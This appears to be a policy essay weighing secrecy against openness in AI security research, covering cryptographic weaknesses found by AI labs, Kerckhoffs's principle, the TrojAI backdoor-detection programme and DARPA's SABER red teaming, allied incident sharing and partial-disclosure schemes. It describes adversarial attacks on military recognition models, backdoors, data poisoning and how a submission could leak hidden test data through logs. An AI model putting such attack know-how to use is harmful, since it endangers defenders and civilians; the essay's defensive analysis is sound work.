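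On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum ones. The NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies also said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. New encryption can't protect messages that adversaries have already copied, so each month of delay adds to what they may eventually read.

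Two days later the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she says being cautious about publishing a discovery is different from slowing discovery, and argues that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

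Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cited her essay in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and promptly told the government. The two companies had restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and exact timelines, and they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement announced no pause, and AFP, in the Khaleej Times report, took it to mean that the companies were still running tests. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

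The companies and Goldwasser therefore accept considerable secrecy. The disagreement is about whether to keep looking for weaknesses. It depends largely on how soon somebody else would find the same ones. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports Goldwasser, but it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones, and both companies have unusually capable models. A pause would limit how much more could be stolen, but it would not protect what the companies have already found, and defenders would learn of new weaknesses later.

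A short pause would also end long before most systems are safe. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order from earlier in 2026 moved federal agencies' deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. To cover that period, the government would have to stop the research for years and hope that foreign laboratories made no progress.

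Anthropic handled a separate set of results more openly. In November it privately shared papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, with the government and outside cryptographers. One paper described a quantum attack that was faster in theory but far too slow at the key sizes people use. Rumours spread before publication. According to a timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a man who had been briefed posted a hash of one paper's title on 29 November. By the next morning somebody had recovered the title from the hash.

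Anthropic published the papers that evening, and a review group of more than 20 cryptographers advised people to keep moving to the new standards. One critic said that weeks of secrecy had caused needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blamed the breathless commentary and wished that people had waited for the disclosure. Private review gave the cryptographers time to assess the attack, but because of the leaks, the public heard about a possible danger before it heard the assessment.

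The government could recommend a remedy for the unpublished weaknesses without describing them, because post-quantum standards already existed. Adversaries can adopt the same standards, so the advice may also reduce the United States' ability to read their messages. If the government issued a similar warning about image recognition, it would have no replacement to recommend.

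## What secrecy costs the defenders, and partial openness

The post-quantum standards that the NSA could recommend in December 2026 came from a public competition. NIST asked for designs in 2016, published them and invited anybody to break them. One candidate, SIKE, was in its fifth year of public scrutiny when two researchers in Belgium broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had kept the designs secret, researchers might have found the flaw only after people relied on SIKE, or a foreign government might have found it first.

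Classifying all research on blue teaming and counter-AI would give up this kind of help. It would also exclude many of the people who know most about AI, leave allies and civilian operators exposed, and perhaps protect secrets that others would soon discover anyway. These are serious objections, though a government has a reasonable reply to each.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual argument for inviting outsiders goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. In 1883 he wrote that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change it whenever they like. This matters because armies lose equipment and soldiers change sides, and replacing a key takes minutes while replacing a whole system can take years. The same reasoning applies to a drone, which may crash in enemy territory.

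The US government ignored this advice with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret. The chip attached a field of data to each call so that police with a warrant could recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a simple flaw that the NSA's closed review had missed. Only a 16-bit checksum protected this field, so a forged field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random fields until one worked, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then make calls that the police could not decrypt. Blaze found the flaw without knowing the cipher, which held up well after the NSA declassified it in 1998.

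Defences for AI have a worse record, since most of the detectors and text filters that outsiders tested failed against attackers who knew how they worked. A government can reply that cleared red teams can run the same tests in private. Those teams will find some flaws, but a larger group can find more. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the participants together beat every scenario, though no single participant did.

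Kerckhoffs's principle supports openness about methods, but it gives no reason to publish a key or an unrepaired flaw in a drone already in service. It also fits AI loosely. An attacker can't break a good cipher without the key, but an image classifier has no secret that protects it as well. The weights are the nearest equivalent, but keeping them secret did little to protect the model in the small test by Zhang and colleagues. Changing the weights is also slow, and the new model may have the same weakness. Publishing a defence helps people find out whether it works, but a sound defence may not exist.

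### An open programme and a secret one

Two US programmes illustrate the open and secret approaches. IARPA's TrojAI, which tested ways to find backdoors, published training models, and teams uploaded their detectors through Google Drive to be scored on a public leaderboard. DARPA's SABER, whose red team attacks military robots, is classified Secret, and its lead contractor must be able to communicate at that level.

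In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues defend their openness by arguing that attackers keep inventing new methods, so the intelligence agencies need talent from around the world. They also admit that they engaged the research community less than they had hoped, although researchers in many countries used the datasets to develop new methods. The entry requirements may partly explain the shortfall. A team had to register through an institution and package its software to run on NIST's computers without supervision, which is a lot of work for an academic with no contract.

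The evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, though combining detectors helped less consistently on the models held in reserve. The programme also depended on a company's openness, because work on large language models could start only after Meta released Llama in February 2023.

Openness also had drawbacks. Detectors often fitted the published models too closely and did worse on unfamiliar ones. An attacker could also download the models and practise building backdoors that known detection methods miss.

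SABER gives up most outside help. When a bidder asked about using a distributed team, such as crowdsourced red teamers, DARPA replied that this would be difficult because the work would take place on site. SABER's clearance rules also keep foreign researchers out of the exercises. In return, its red team can attack working military vehicles, an opportunity that no open programme is likely to offer.

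The case for secrecy is stronger for SABER than for TrojAI. TrojAI's evaluators built their models for the test, so a flaw in one of them endangered nobody, while a flaw that SABER finds may exist in equipment that soldiers will use. This is a reason to protect SABER's results, but a weaker reason to review every paper on general methods, especially since SABER starts from public work. In its call for bids, DARPA asks contractors to survey existing techniques, which the baseline experiments rely on.

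### Allies, civilians and misread failures

Keeping a weakness secret also hides it from friendly organisations whose systems share it. Armed forces depend on many such organisations. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) notes that much of the computing and telecommunications infrastructure relevant to military command is civilian-owned and outside defence ministries' direct control.

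The data may be civilian too. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes AI systems that advise commanders by combining intelligence with commercial and open-source data. In one case, such a system led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded it. Whatever caused that mistake, an adversary could try to cause a similar one by planting false data with a commercial supplier. The supplier is more likely to catch the false data if somebody has told it what to look for.

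A government can reply that the adversary would hear such a warning too, which is a good reason to leave out details. The objection is weaker when the warning goes only to a few close allies, who already handle one another's secrets.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (September 2026) examines the case for telling allies more. RAND's European branch carried out the study for the British Foreign Office. The team analysed five scenarios to explore how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure could affect *strategic stability*, a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force.

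One finding is that adversaries and allies will have less confidence in Britain's defence if they think its AI systems are easy to attack, even if they are wrong. This can support secrecy, because publishing a drone's failures might encourage an adversary, but it can also support openness, because an ally that sees no test results has little reason to trust the drone.

RAND also found that it can be hard to tell an attack on an AI system from an ordinary malfunction, and harder still to establish who was responsible. Both problems can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. Attack tools are becoming available to non-state groups, which increases the number of suspects. Some communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant for conventional forces could accidentally disrupt nuclear command and lead to escalation. The team thought that attacks on AI systems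 may generally favour offence over defence.

Secrecy between allies can make such mistakes more likely. Suppose an American team knows that pale netting hides trucks from a certain recognition model, and an allied air force uses the same model without knowing this. When its drones suddenly stop reporting trucks near a tense border, its commanders may suspect a hack. If they knew about the netting, they could check the pictures for it before accusing anyone.

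RAND recommends that governments share more with allies and partners about threats, incidents, new attack techniques and the difficulty of attribution. It also wants them to review serious incidents and agree on ways of communicating with adversaries in a crisis. The study uses scenarios, which can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely it is, so it doesn't measure how much sharing would help. Allies can exchange classified reports, so the advice is compatible with a good deal of secrecy and is mainly an argument against markings that keep a report within one country.

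### How hard know-how is to contain

Secrecy has these drawbacks whether or not it works, and it may not work for long. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies could protect the methods behind their models. These methods are valuable because, between 2012 and 2023, improvements in them halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance. But unlike a model's weights, which can stay on a few guarded servers, a method also exists in documents, conversations and people's memories.

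How hard a piece of know-how is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where they keep it, and whether outsiders can observe it. The fact that pale netting hides trucks is nearly the hardest kind to protect. It fits in one sentence, every driver who has to hang the netting must know at least part of it, and a satellite can photograph the netting once it is up. Software that designs patches for a particular drone is easier to protect. It may run to thousands of lines, only a few engineers need it, and they can keep it on one computer.

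The 20 experts the team consulted were most concerned about people. Employees give away sensitive information in casual conversation or in conference talks, and technical controls do little to stop them. The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or former employees.

The other extreme is a state that assigns 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion to one operation. To withstand most such operations, a company would need staff with security clearances, travel restrictions, on-site housing and a ban on remote work. Nobody could work in more than one of its most secret compartments, which is especially awkward in AI, where researchers often combine ideas from different areas. On a blue team, the engineer repairing a drone's camera model might never hear about an attack on the drone's thermal sensor.

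Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base these judgements on expert opinion, not counts of leaks. The experts agreed that the strictest measures are expensive but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the expense. The basic measures are cheap and stop many leaks, so a government can reasonably hope to protect a few findings for a limited time. Protecting a whole field of research for ten years is much less realistic.

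Somebody else may also discover a secret method independently. Some methods give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks, others for years. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations achieve, and that AI is easing this shortage. If the same happens in counter-AI, a rival will need fewer specialists to find an attack that American researchers are keeping secret. A counterargument is that rediscovery depends on access, since many laboratories can find a new way to compute patches but few can test a particular military drone.

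### Why officials classify too much

Under the classification rules, officials should choose openness when they have significant doubt, but their incentives favor secrecy. An official may lose their job for releasing something harmful, but is unlikely to hear again about a harmless report they marked Secret. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, partly because excessive secrecy had kept agencies from sharing information. In 2026 the Air Force was still reporting frequent overclassification.

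One line in a classification guide can harm blue-team work. Suppose a guide classifies the coverings that fool a drone's model as Secret. A cautious engineer may then mark the whole repair report Secret, including the advice to clean the thermal camera before each flight and to act on its detections even when the model's output contradicts them. The adversary learns nothing, but the technician who looks after the camera has no clearance and never sees the advice, so the drone keeps missing trucks.

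### Forms of partial openness

A government can share part of what it knows in several ways:

| Arrangement | What it reveals | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Open methods, secret system details | General attacks and defences | A system's sensors, model, training data and known flaws |
| Hidden test sets | The task, some examples and the scores | The rest of the test data |
| Delayed publication | The finding, after an agreed time | The finding while people repair their systems |
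| Cleared staff at companies | The finding, to a few named people | The finding, from everybody else |
| Incident-sharing groups | What went wrong and what helped, to members | The victim's identity and details of its system |

*Publishing methods while keeping system details secret* comes closest to Kerckhoffs's principle. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published a framework for understanding attacks on machine learning, meant to give defenders a common language. Such a framework describes types of attack without identifying any British system vulnerable to them.

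Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends a similar division for NATO. The alliance would hide the inner workings of its sensitive AI systems so that an adversary could not judge the real cost of attacking them, but it would share unclassified information with industry and hold regular joint exercises in red teaming and data poisoning. Kunertova adds that NATO itself must be able to tell interference from a technical failure, so the people who run a system need access to its inner workings.

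Keeping a model's details secret makes more work for an adversary. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many attacks designed to hide objects are impractical partly because they require so much knowledge of the target. But attacks transfer between models, so secrecy can't make a weak model safe.

*Hidden test sets*, like TrojAI's, let outsiders work on a problem without seeing all the data. The Air Force could do the same by publishing ordinary pictures of vehicles, keeping pictures of its own camouflage secret, and running outsiders' detectors on both.

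The Air Force would have to change how TrojAI handled log files. TrojAI returned them to each team to help with debugging, but a team could submit a program that copied secret pictures into its log. TrojAI also had a separate server that ran submissions on a few published models. The Air Force could similarly return logs only from runs on public data, and give a single score for the secret data. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information. Even 100 submissions would reveal less than 84 bytes, far too little for a photograph. But the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the secret pictures include netting, needs only one bit, so the Air Force would still have to limit submissions and know who was making them.

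*Delayed publication* suits a flaw that somebody can repair. TrojAI's report describes how researchers at the security company Wiz found a way into private files belonging to customers of SAP's AI platform. As is usual, they gave SAP time to fix the problem before they published.

A longer delay in disclosing a flaw gives attackers more time to find it. If a repair takes three months and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in any month, the attacker has a 14% chance of finding it before the repair is ready. If the owner tells nobody else for two years, the attacker has a 71% chance of finding it while everyone else with the same flaw is still exposed. A delay should therefore have a fixed end date, which officials extend only for a stated reason.

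*Cleared staff at companies* can repair a product without a public announcement. SABER already relies on contractors with clearances. This would be harder for a supplier that sells the same model to ports. Its cleared engineer could add pictures of trucks under netting to the training data but could not tell colleagues why, much as the designers of DES published its tables without explaining them. Colleagues might guess the reason from the pictures, so the engineer could add pictures of a dozen other coverings to make the netting less conspicuous. The update would protect every customer who installs it, but this approach does not help companies without cleared staff, which include most small firms and many foreign ones.

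*Incident-sharing groups* let members learn from attacks on one another. American banks, power companies and other industries have run such groups since around 2000, and the White House proposed one for AI in its July 2025 AI action plan. After an incident like the one with the netting, a member could usefully report that a detector had missed covered vehicles, that a thermal camera had caught the error, and that automatically labelled training data was the cause, without naming the drone, the unit or the place.

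Members can't count on such a report staying private. If a group has 50 members and each has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is 64%. Reports should therefore contain only what members could tolerate an adversary reading, and a smaller group of allies can exchange the rest at a classified level.

Sharing also helps with the attribution problem that RAND identified. If five allied units in different climates report the same failure in the same week, they can rule out the weather as the cause, and if only three of them had installed the latest update, they can probably rule out the update too.
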